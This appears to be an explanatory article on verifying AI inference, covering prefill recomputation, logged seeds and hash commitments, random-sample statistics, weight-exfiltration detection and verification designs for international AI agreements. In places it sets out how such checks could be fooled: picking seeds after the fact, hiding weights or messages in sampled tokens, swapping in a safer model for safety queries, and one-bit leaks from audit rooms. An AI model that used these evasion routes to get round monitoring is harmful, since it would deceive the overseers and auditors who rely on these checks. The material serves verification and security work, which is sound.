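# Verifying AI inference: recomputing outputs in prefill mode and screening them for compliance with lightweight classifiers

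## What the verifier has to establish

AI inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Most people who use large language models send their requests to a provider, which runs the model and returns its outputs. These users have little choice but to trust the provider's account of how it produced those outputs. Inference verification is the set of methods another party, the verifier, can use to test that account.

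Suppose a law firm pays a hosting company for access to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose developer, Meta, publishes its weights (the 70 billion numbers set during training). The firm sends a contract and asks for a three-sentence summary. The company returns one and bills the firm for using that model. A verifier can check the summary in two ways. A correctness check tests whether the named model produced it in the way the company claims. A compliance check tests whether a stated rule, such as a usage policy, a law or a treaty, permits this content and this use of the model.

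"Correctness" here has nothing to do with whether the summary is accurate. A model that runs exactly as promised can still misread a contract.

An answer can pass either check and fail the other. If the host quietly used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to save money, the summary fails the correctness check even though its content breaks no rule. If another customer asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen and the full 70B model gives it, at the promised precision and settings, the output passes the correctness check but breaks the rule on content.

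### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model makes one calculation through all its layers, a forward pass, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The serving software turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. If $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

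$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Here is an invented case with only four candidates to follow "The capital of France is":

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 97.9% | 83.1% | 57.9% |
| the | 3 | 1.8% | 11.2% | 21.3% |
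| a | 2 | 0.2% | 4.1% | 12.9% |
| Lyon | 1 | under 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.8% |

At a temperature of zero the software simply takes the top token every time.

Two filters usually remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k filtering keeps the *k* highest-scoring tokens. Top-p filtering keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. At T = 1 in the table, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only "Paris" and "the", which together reach 94.3%, while a top-p of 0.99 keeps all four tokens. Anthropic's engineering report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 and 0.999 as the company's typical top-p thresholds.

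The draw is pseudorandom. A computer generates the "random" numbers by formula from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern inference software uses the Gumbel-Max trick, which draws one random number $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest value of $\ell_i + T z_i$. If the seed gives 0.2 for "Paris" and 2.9 for "the", then at T = 1 "the" scores 3.0 + 2.9 = 5.9 and "Paris" scores 5.0 + 0.2 = 5.2, so the software picks "the" (assuming neither of the other two tokens scores higher). Anyone who has the logits, the settings and the seed can therefore work out which token should have come next. However, small numerical differences between honest runs of the same model, called benign noise, can occasionally change the result when the top scores are close.

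Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in one parallel pass, which is possible because they are all known from the start. In decode, it produces new tokens one at a time, since each depends on the ones before it. All the tokens in a finished answer are known, so the verifier can run the prompt and answer through the model together in prefill and obtain the logits at every position in less computing time than it took to generate the text.

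The verifier compares the answer with the specification, which is everything the provider claims about the run. Karvonen and colleagues include the model's architecture and weights, its numerical precision, the temperature, the top-k and top-p settings and the seed. They treat the correctness check as a statistical test between two hypotheses. The first is that the provider followed the specification, so any differences between its tokens and the verifier's are benign noise. The second is that something departed from the specification, which could be the weights or just a temperature of 1.1 when the provider claimed 1.0.

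### Three verifiers and what they can see

A customer of a hosting company has the least information. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing hosts from outside, assumes that the customer has only the prompts and the returned text, with no seeds or token probabilities. It does not even assume that the host applies the temperature the customer asked for. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes outside auditors as being in the same position, with a fixed user interface and no internal logs. If the model has open weights, the customer can download them and run a reference copy, but may still not know all the host's settings. Honest hosts use different filters, add penalties against repetition and insert default system prompts (instructions that precede the customer's own text), usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* found that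 one model developer's own service applied a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that had already appeared. A customer who reran the model without that penalty would see discrepancies and might wrongly suspect that the host had substituted another model.

A laboratory checking its own servers has the weights, knows which software it deployed and can log every seed. Its main limitation is access to users' conversations. Anthropic, for example, reports that its privacy controls restrict how and when engineers can view interactions with Claude, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback.

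An inspector acting under a law or an international agreement sees what the rules oblige the provider to hand over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at the RAND policy institute and elsewhere, gives the most detailed proposal for this case. Organisations that use AI chips on a large scale would declare their model weights, training and usage data, and code. Providers would also record their random seeds for reruns and store prompts, possibly only a sample and possibly only for days. Because a rival state would want to steal the weights, the declared material would go into hardware that both sides have secured. The inspector's program would run there and output little more than a verdict, so the inspector would never handle the weights directly.

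| Verifier | Weights | Seeds and settings | Prompts and outputs | Server logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Only for open-weight models | Requested settings; usually no seed | Its own | None |
| Laboratory | Full access | Full access, if it records them | Subject to its privacy rules | Full access |
| Inspector | Through secured hardware | If the provider must record and declare them | Stored records or a sample | As far as the rules require |

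The inspector's row describes a proposed design, and Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they rely on do not exist yet or have not faced serious attack. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six technology companies in the United States agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. But the White House accord behind that promise is voluntary, and Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* says it sets no detailed technical standard for what an auditor must test. It is unclear whether these auditors will have access to seeds or server logs.

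### Why the provider's claim may be false

The obvious motive is to save money, either by serving a smaller model, which needs less computing per token, or by quantizing the same model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits each. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls quantization the "cost-relevant same-weights cheat". Miao and Fang (2025), in *User-side Model Consistency Monitoring for Open Source Large Language Models Inference Services*, add that customers may well notice worse text but have no evidence of the cheating, and that a dishonest host can use its savings to undercut honest ones.

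A host can send only some requests to a substitute model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which deals with services that resell access to many models through one interface, distinguishes this mixed routing from full substitution. Mixed routing is harder to catch. If a host diverts one request in ten, a customer who checks a single answer has a 90% chance of picking a genuine one.

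The best numbers on how often this happens come from a study of unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in regions where the developers do not sell them. It identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and audited 24 endpoints (individual models on offer) from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed an identity test that compares a service's responses with those of known models, and another three deviated substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is evidence that the reseller swapped models, but does not prove it or show intent. They also excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's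 Azure and the routing service OpenRouter, so these failure rates should not be assumed to apply to established hosts. The evidence on those hosts is thinner, though Karvonen and colleagues cite large quality differences between hosts of the open model Kimi K2.

Honest providers can also serve incorrect outputs by accident. Anthropic's postmortem describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, one of them in the sampling step. Claude runs across many chips, which makes sorting the probabilities for top-p filtering slow, so Anthropic used an approximate top-k operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly and should err only on improbable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token, such as "Paris" in the table above.

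In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the top token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero and added a workaround, which happened to mask the deeper problem. They removed the workaround on 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), believing they had fixed the cause. They rolled the change back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the pattern. The bug therefore ran for well over a week on one model and more than two weeks on the other. Karvonen and colleagues also blame it for Thai and Chinese characters that appeared in English answers, but Anthropic says a separate misconfiguration caused those.

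The bug was hard to catch because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer still scores well. Another of the three bugs sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests for that model when it began on 5 August, and 16% in its worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine load-balancing change. A correctness check has an advantage over benchmarks in detecting sampling faults, because a missing top token should leave a trace at the position where it went missing, even if the final answer is fine.

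Recomputing outputs would not catch every problem that users notice. In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time in the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to be brief. The inference layer was working properly, so rerunning the model on exactly the input it received would presumably have produced matching output. A verifier can flag changes like these only if the specification covers the hidden prompt, default settings and conversation history that the model is supposed to receive.

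### What lies outside the two checks

Baker and colleagues build their framework around the distinction between correctness and compliance. A provider can break a rule by making a false declaration, or by honestly declaring something the rule forbids and hoping that nobody notices. Subgoal 1.A is to verify that models and outputs "were generated as claimed". For inference, one way to do this is to rerun a random sample of prompts. Subgoal 1.B is to check whether the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires, assuming the declaration is accurate. This includes screening outputs, but also other checks such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

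*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches how one country could screen the inputs and outputs of another country's AI models. The first country develops a classifier, which the second must run on its models' inputs and outputs. The classifier can send back only a tiny message, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". Anything marked "not permitted" could go to a multinational committee working on computers with no outside connection.

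Subgoal 1.B depends on 1.A. Baker and colleagues describe a provider whose code swaps in a safer model whenever a query concerns safety. A classifier would flag none of the safer model's answers, and the inspector would misjudge the model the provider had declared. Subgoal 1.A does not depend on 1.B. The law firm from the start of this section only wants to know whether it got the model it paid for, and 1.A is enough for that.

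The inspector must also check for computing that the provider never declared. Subgoal 2.A is to verify that declared clusters are not doing large amounts of undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would estimate how much work the chips did using power meters and other sensors, then check whether the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. Model swaps matter here too, because a provider that serves a smaller model than it declares can use the freed chips for other work. Subgoal 2.B is to verify that there are no hidden clusters, for instance by tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, or through whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

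Recomputing outputs and classifying them does little for subgoal 2.B. A provider with something to hide will choose the subgoal where it is least likely to get caught, so Baker and colleagues consider the whole regime about as strong as its weakest part. They also limit their aims to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, so a prohibited use that needs only a handful of chips could go undetected, however good the checks on declared outputs are.

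## What to record, and how to choose the outputs to check

To recompute an answer, a verifier needs a record of everything that went into producing it, including the prompts, seeds and settings that customers do not see.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a log for laboratories that check their own servers. The log holds each request's input, output and seed, with references to the exact model release and code version. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for reruns that match the original bit for bit. This requires recording more detail about the hardware and about batches, the groups of requests that a server processes together.

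| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Input tokens, including the system prompt, earlier conversation and any formatting the software adds | The verifier computes logits for a different context, so honest answers look wrong |
| Output tokens | The verifier has nothing to compare. Plain text is not quite enough, because the same text can split into tokens in several ways |
| Seed, and the method that turns it into draws | The verifier can tell whether a token was likely, but not whether it was the one the draw should have picked |
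| Temperature, top-k, top-p and any penalties | The verifier works from the wrong probabilities and may reject honest tokens |
| Weights, in the numerical format the provider served | The verifier tests the answer against a different model |
| Software versions, chip type and how the provider split the model across chips | Benign noise grows, and more honest tokens fail to match |
| Batch size at each forward pass, or the whole batch | Exact replay fails, and the verifier has to fall back on a statistical comparison |

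Cankaya says the batch size is the only hardware or software detail that changes while the server is running. Logging it requires one whole number per forward pass.

The verifier's software must also use the random numbers in the same way as the provider's, because two sampling methods can pick different tokens from the same seed and probabilities. One method is the Gumbel-Max trick. Another, the inverse probability transform, lays the candidates' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a number in that range and picks the token whose stretch contains it. In the "capital of France" example at T = 1, "Paris" covers 0 to 0.831 and "the" covers 0.831 to 0.943, so a draw of 0.9 gives "the". According to Rinberg and colleagues, the serving program vLLM uses Gumbel-Max, while Ollama and Hugging Face's software use the transform.

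When top-p filtering leaves only one candidate, Ollama takes that token without drawing a random number. Verification software that draws one anyway is then one number ahead in the random sequence, and an honestly generated answer can fail to match from that point on.

Many providers also speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept a proposed token only if the large model would have picked the same one. Others accept any token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability, which gives a dishonest provider more room to insert its own tokens. The log has to include which version ran.

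Recording the seed is of little use if the provider can choose it afterwards. Suppose a provider used a cheaper model and got "the", which the declared model would have produced 11.2% of the time. The provider could try seeds on the declared model until one gave "the", which takes about nine tries on average, and log that seed. This search is easy for a one-word answer but infeasible for a long one, because the probabilities multiply. Rinberg and colleagues worry about a related trick, in which an attacker restarts generation until the random draws happen to encode a hidden message. They require a trusted generator that ties the random numbers to the request, and a limit on retries.

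### Committing to the record

A provider that finds out which answers the verifier wants to see could rewrite those records before handing them over. Commitment prevents this. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string, or hash (256 bits with the common SHA-256 function). Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The procedure runs as follows:

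1. The provider answers the request and writes the record.
2. It hashes the record and sends the hash to the verifier, who notes when it arrived.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The provider opens those records, meaning that it hands over their full contents, either to the verifier or to a secure computer.
5. The verifier hashes the contents. If the result matches the hash from step 2, the record has not changed, and the verifier reruns the model on it.

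In Cankaya's design, a provider fails the audit if it cannot produce a record or if the record it produces does not match its hash. Without this rule, a provider could pass by deleting incriminating records.

A busy provider can send one hash for many answers by building a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single root hash remains. For about a million records, the root is still 32 bytes long, and the provider can prove that a record is in the tree by supplying 20 other hashes. Rinberg and colleagues suggest one tree for inference records and another for versions of the model. Other systems in the laboratory would keep copies of the hashes they encounter and occasionally check that these are still in the tree, so an intruder would have to break into many systems at once to alter the history.

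A commitment shows that a record has not changed, but the record could have been false from the start. A host could send the law firm the 8B model's summary while committing to the summary that the 70B model would have written, and the rerun would still match the record. Someone therefore has to check the record against what was sent. A customer can compare the opened record with the answer it received. An inspector has no copy of the answer, so the designs for rival states put a recording device on the cable.

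Hashes can also reveal short messages. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider a chat service that streams its answers one token at a time. If each token had its own hash and the rest of the message were predictable, a verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary and find the one that matches. They assume that the verifier has a chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner's, capable of 200 trillion hashes a second. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, that chip could try every plausible six-token sequence and about half of the seven-token ones in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together. A provider that does its own hashing can also add a long random number to each record, which makes guessing impractical.

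### Picking at random

The verifier must keep its choice of outputs secret until the provider has committed, and the provider must not be able to predict or influence that choice. If the verifier checks every thousandth answer, for example, the provider knows which answers won't be checked. Special test prompts have a similar weakness, because a provider that recognises them can send them to the genuine model. A customer does better to check a random sample of its ordinary requests.

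Rinberg and colleagues think a random draw inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that other software cannot read or alter, would almost certainly be good enough for a laboratory. Two parties who distrust each other can use a coin-flip protocol, in which each commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither party can steer the result alone. Cankaya and colleagues use this protocol to generate random values for network traffic, but it would also work for choosing records.

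The number of checks follows from a short calculation. If a fraction $f$ of outputs breaks the specification, one randomly chosen output is fine with probability $1 - f$, and $n$ of them are all fine with probability $(1 - f)^n$. A perfect test therefore catches at least one bad output with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With $f$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 3,000, $(1 - f)^n$ is about 0.05, so the verifier has a 95% chance of catching something. Cankaya gives these values:

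| Outputs checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are bad | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are bad | Upper limit on the bad share after a clean result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | about 100% | 95.0% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

The last column applies when the verifier has found no bad outputs. If more than about 0.1% of outputs were bad, 3,000 checks would all come back clean less than 5% of the time. This upper limit on the share of bad outputs is approximately 3 divided by the number of checks.

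The misrouting bug at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of requests, so a random sample of 300 would have had a 91% chance of including at least one misrouted request. In its worst hour, the bug affected 16% of requests, and a random sample of 18 would have had a 96% chance.

The number of checks needed to catch a given rate of cheating hardly depends on total traffic. One of Cankaya's examples is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, which answers about 17 billion requests a day. Checking 3,000 of those requests, or one in 5.7 million, gives the verifier a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 0.1% of them. That rate amounts to 17 million violations a day. If there are only 100 a day, the same 3,000 checks have about one chance in 57,000 of hitting one. Random reruns are therefore good at catching a host that swaps models to save money, because it has to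 do so often for the savings to add up. They are unlikely to find a rare dangerous answer, which is a reason to run lightweight classifiers over all the traffic.

The limits also apply only to the pool the verifier sampled from. If one model handles 1% of a provider's traffic, about 30 of the 3,000 checks will be of its outputs. Even if all 30 pass, nearly 10% of that model's outputs could be bad.

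Real tests miss some bad outputs. If a test flags a bad output with probability $s$, its sensitivity, the chance of at least one catch becomes

$$P = 1 - (1 - sf)^n$$

At a sensitivity of 50%, 3,000 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one violation when 0.1% of outputs are violations, and the verifier needs about 6,000 checks to get back to 95%. At a sensitivity of 10%, it needs about 30,000. These figures assume that each miss is independent of the others. If the test cannot detect a certain kind of change at all, more checks will not help.

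Tests also flag some honest outputs. At a false positive rate of 1%, 3,000 checks produce about 30 false alarms, compared with three real violations if 0.1% of outputs are bad. A single flag is then weak evidence of a violation, and the verifier needs a sample with enough bad outputs to stand out from the false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages are bad, a verifier needs 460 samples to be 99% confident of including at least one bad message, and 12,460 to be equally confident of including at least 100.

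They also consider a target of 1,000 bad messages, which takes roughly 108,000 samples by the same reasoning. That is about 0.02% of a day's traffic for the service they have in mind, which sends out a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages.

These numbers assume that bad messages are scattered independently through the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine evidence from many tokens, since an attacker might use all of one user's messages, the first token of many users' answers, or everything from one chip. A verifier who averages scores by user could miss a fault confined to one chip.

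### A laboratory checking its own servers

Rinberg and colleagues designed their system to stop the theft of model weights. In their scenario, an attacker who has taken over an inference server hides the weights in ordinary-looking answers, which an accomplice outside collects. This requires changing some of the tokens, and rerunning the answers with the logged seeds can expose the changes. The reruns also reveal bugs.

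The API server, which passes messages between users and the inference server, writes the log because the attacker controls everything the inference server sends. A separate verification server reruns a random subset of the logged requests in prefill on a trusted copy of the model and code. If the recomputed outputs differ from the logged ones by more than a preset threshold, the security team investigates. It might limit how much text a suspect user or machine can output, quarantine a server, or contact the user to check for an innocent explanation. The laboratory could also hold back each answer until the verification server has passed it, and regenerate any that fail.

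The log has to be complete, so no message may leave the data centre unless the system can pair it with a logged input. The attacker must also have no side channel, such as the timing of messages.

The verification server must run its code faithfully even with an intruder already inside the laboratory's systems. This is easier to ensure than it is for the inference servers, because the verification server does not need to be fast. Its code can be simple, and separate teams can run independent copies. After a break-in, the laboratory can restore a version of the code from before the intruder arrived. An intruder could also use the verification server to steal the weights, so the laboratory has to restrict what leaves it, ideally to the verdict alone.

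Weights and prompts stay inside the company, but its staff might read users' conversations during an investigation. To limit this, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change at regular intervals and looking more closely only when a count passes a set limit.

This arrangement would not convince an outsider. The laboratory runs the log, the verification server and the random selection, so a dishonest laboratory could fake all of them.

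### Two states that do not trust each other

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and its companies may be colluding to break an agreement, while the state that checks them may be trying to steal their weights and data. Neither side will rely on a chip that the other supplied. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical doping of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya's design therefore has no digital processor that both sides must trust. They only have to agree on parts simple enough to inspect, such as optical splitters, which use fused glass fibres to send the same light down two paths.

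Network taps, devices on the cables between the AI servers and the outside world, record the traffic by hashing it in fixed slices, without working out where one answer ends and the next begins. A splitter sends the hashes to both sides. The provider recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sends nothing else. The provider also stores the traffic and writes a manifest of which slices belong to which request.

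Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 network packets per hash and one token per packet. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To open that hash, the provider has to supply the prompts for both. Larger slices mean fewer hashes to store but more computation to rerun for each challenge.

Their version of the tap, the Secure Gateway Device, also overwrites free fields in packet headers and evens out the packets' timing, so that the provider cannot use either to smuggle out results. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard disks for this would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Most of the volume is overhead, since a streamed message takes about 200 bytes to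 deliver one token.

When the verifier challenges a hash, the provider sends the matching traffic and the details needed for a rerun into an audit room inside its own data centre. The room is air-gapped, with no connection to other networks apart from a few monitored links. It holds at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hash, reruns the computation and screens the content for compliance. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If nothing is wrong, the result may be just the challenged hashes.

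AI chips are too complex for either side to trust fully, so each side uses a small, simple computer to compare the recomputed output with the one the provider claimed. This computer gives the AI chip the inputs but withholds the claimed output, so a compromised chip cannot copy it and has to do the computation.

Prompts and weights never leave the site, even in encrypted form. But the verifier's cluster handles them inside the room, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. For instance, the cluster could send a one-bit signal by intentionally returning a result that differs from the other clusters' results, so the two sides must agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

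Verification depends on physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors have to ensure that the provider cannot reach its servers by an unmonitored route, such as radio signals or power lines. Taps on the outside cables are meant to stop the results of secret computing from leaving the data centre, but they cannot directly stop the computing itself.

So far these are designs on paper. Cankaya calls his design a working draft and asks readers to point out errors. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They note that other researchers have already built devices that clean up packets at the higher speed.

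The two states would also have to decide what to do when a rerun fails. The provider may have lied, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the audit software may have mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya argues that the threat of being caught deters much less if a provider can always blame a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps that disclose progressively more and end in a finding of either error or malice, though he does not specify the steps.

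## Recomputing a completion in one prefill pass

Once the provider has opened a record, the verifier has the prompt, the claimed answer and the settings. It can then recompute the answer in four steps:

1. Join the prompt's tokens and the answer's tokens into one sequence.
2. Run the specified model over the whole sequence in a single forward pass.
3. Read the logits at each position, starting from the prompt's last token.
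4. Compare each set of logits with the token that comes next in the record.

The logits at each position score the candidates for the next token. If the law firm's contract takes up 1,500 tokens and the summary another 500, the logits at position 1,500 score candidates for the summary's first token, and those at position 1,999 score candidates for its last. Models mark the end of an answer with a special token. If the record includes that token, the verifier can also test whether the model would have stopped there or the provider cut the answer short to save money.

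One pass is enough because the calculation at each position uses only that token and the ones before it. The logits at position 1,600 are the same whether the text ends there or continues for 400 more tokens. They also match the logits the provider used to choose token 1,601, apart from small numerical differences between prefill and decode.

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the pass gives the probability of every answer token in its context. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes how to score a whole answer from these values:

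$$\log \Pr(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The verifier can calculate this without the seed.

A verifier can save work by checking only the first 100 tokens of an answer. To check the last 100, it has to run the model on everything before them too.

### Why the verifier does not write its own answer

Rerunning the prompt with the same seed and checking for the same answer is unreliable, because benign noise can change the output. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software at temperature zero and got 80 different answers from a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

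A single early difference is enough to change everything after it, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose the law firm asks for a five-word summary of a clause and receives "The tenant pays monthly rent". "The" and "Rent" were almost tied for first place, and on the verifier's machine "Rent" comes out slightly ahead. (The example is invented and treats each word as one token.)

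| Position | Provider's answer | Verifier writes its own answer | Verifier predicts each word from the provider's earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | Rent | Rent |
| 2 | tenant | is | tenant |
| 3 | pays | due | pays |
| 4 | monthly | each | monthly |
| 5 | rent | month | rent |

The verifier's own answer differs at all five positions, although the provider did nothing wrong. In the last column, the model would have picked "Rent" but continues from the provider's "The", so its next prediction starts from the same text as the provider's. Only that position differs, and the two words had nearly equal scores.

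When Karvonen and colleagues checked honest answers this way with a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched. At a 98% match rate, a 300-token answer would contain about six mismatches. If mismatches were independent, regenerating the answer from scratch would reproduce all 300 tokens only about 0.2% of the time.

However, a model produces logits for any text, including text it didn't generate, so completing the pass doesn't prove that the recorded tokens came from the model. The verifier still has to judge whether they fit the logits.

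### Why one pass costs less

Prefill and decode do essentially the same arithmetic. Each token requires about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token in either phase. The phases differ in how often the chip fetches the weights from memory.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Epoch, sets out the calculation, using Nvidia's H100 chip as its main example. In theory, an H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.3 trillion bytes per second from memory. A 16-bit Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too much for one H100, but splitting the model across several chips divides the reading and the arithmetic equally, so the comparison still holds.

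For a single user, decoding one token takes about 42 milliseconds to read the weights at one chip's speed and only 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The chip has to read all the weights again for each token, so a 500-token summary takes about 21 seconds. In prefill, the chip reads the weights once and uses them for all 2,000 tokens of contract and summary. The arithmetic takes 280 milliseconds and can overlap with the reading, so the whole recheck takes about 0.3 seconds.

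No commercial provider serves one user at a time, though. Servers decode requests in batches, and every request in a batch shares the same reading of the weights. Erdil's simplest formula for the chip time per token is

$$\text{GPU seconds per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{bB},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $p$ the bytes per weight, $b$ the number of requests in the batch, $B$ the memory speed in bytes per second and $C$ the arithmetic speed in operations per second. The first term is the time spent reading weights and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. They are equal at a batch size of $pC/2B$, which is about 300 for an H100 with 16-bit weights. Beyond that point, larger batches save nothing more.

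In practice providers use smaller batches, because users do not like waiting and a large model runs on several chips that have to exchange partial results many times for each token. Erdil's full model, which includes these delays, gives an efficient setup for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits of 13 chips and a batch of 136 requests, with each user receiving 83 tokens a second. The chips then do only about 17% of the arithmetic they could. Erdil expects prefill to reach 50% or more, because users hardly notice a few extra milliseconds before the first word. A prompt token should therefore take about a third as much chip time as an output token.

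To produce each token, decode also has to read the whole key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token the model has already processed. The requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache, so larger batches do not reduce the amount of cache read per token.

Providers already exploit the same gap through speculative decoding, in which the large model checks all the draft model's proposed tokens in one pass. *Efficient LLM Inference over Heterogeneous Edge Networks with Speculative Decoding* (2025) treats the large model's first check as the same computation as prefill. In the version Erdil describes, if the draft model gave a token probability $q_i$ and the large model gives it $p_i$, the software accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p_i/q_i)$. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected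 token from a corrected distribution. If the draft model proposes five tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, one pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average.

A prefill recheck resembles speculative decoding with the entire answer as the draft, except that the verifier continues past a mismatch. A provider that uses speculative decoding already gets some of prefill's efficiency, so the verifier's efficiency advantage should be smaller.

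### How big the saving is

Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at 3–5 times that of decode, and Rinberg and colleagues put it at "typically" 3–10 times. Throughput here means tokens processed per second on the same hardware, so these figures compare the hardware time used per token. Both papers cite Erdil, so the two estimates are not independent.

Erdil estimates a range of 3–5 for short contexts at practical speeds. The estimate comes from a model of the hardware and assumes that the provider uses its chips well during prefill. The 50% utilisation for prefill is also an expectation. The figure of 10 does not appear in Erdil's paper, but the gap can be that wide when batches are small or contexts are long.

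Prices allow only a rough check, because they include profit margins and reflect competition, which makes them weak evidence about costs. Erdil notes that a threefold gap matched the difference between OpenAI's input and output token prices for GPT-4o in 2024. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which compares models on legal documents, reports that Google charged $4 per million input tokens and $18 per million output tokens for Gemini Pro on requests with over 200,000 input tokens, a ratio of 4.5.

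Energy measurements also support the claim that prompt tokens take few resources to process. *Towards Green AI* (2026) measured the energy that ten models used on programming tasks. With answers capped at 300 tokens, roughly tripling the input length raised prefill's share of the energy by only 0.4% to 2.5%. Prefill used much less energy than decode except when the input was far longer than the output, as in a test with 4,000–8,000 input tokens and at most 10 output tokens. These measurements do not test the throughput ratio on a busy server. Public measurements of that ratio seem to be scarce, so 3–5 is best treated as a reasonable estimate.

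### VeriLLM's figure of 1%

In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) claim a much lower figure, with a recheck taking about 1% as much compute as the original inference. They designed their system for open networks where strangers rent out their GPUs. The network splits a model's layers into segments. One machine runs each segment and several others verify its work. Each verifier receives the internal values that entered the segment, runs only that segment's layers over all the tokens in one prefill pass, and compares its results with the original machine's.

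Verifiers might approve every completion without recomputing it. To prevent this, each verifier must commit to its own results before a random draw selects the values it must reveal, and it loses a deposit if those values are wrong.

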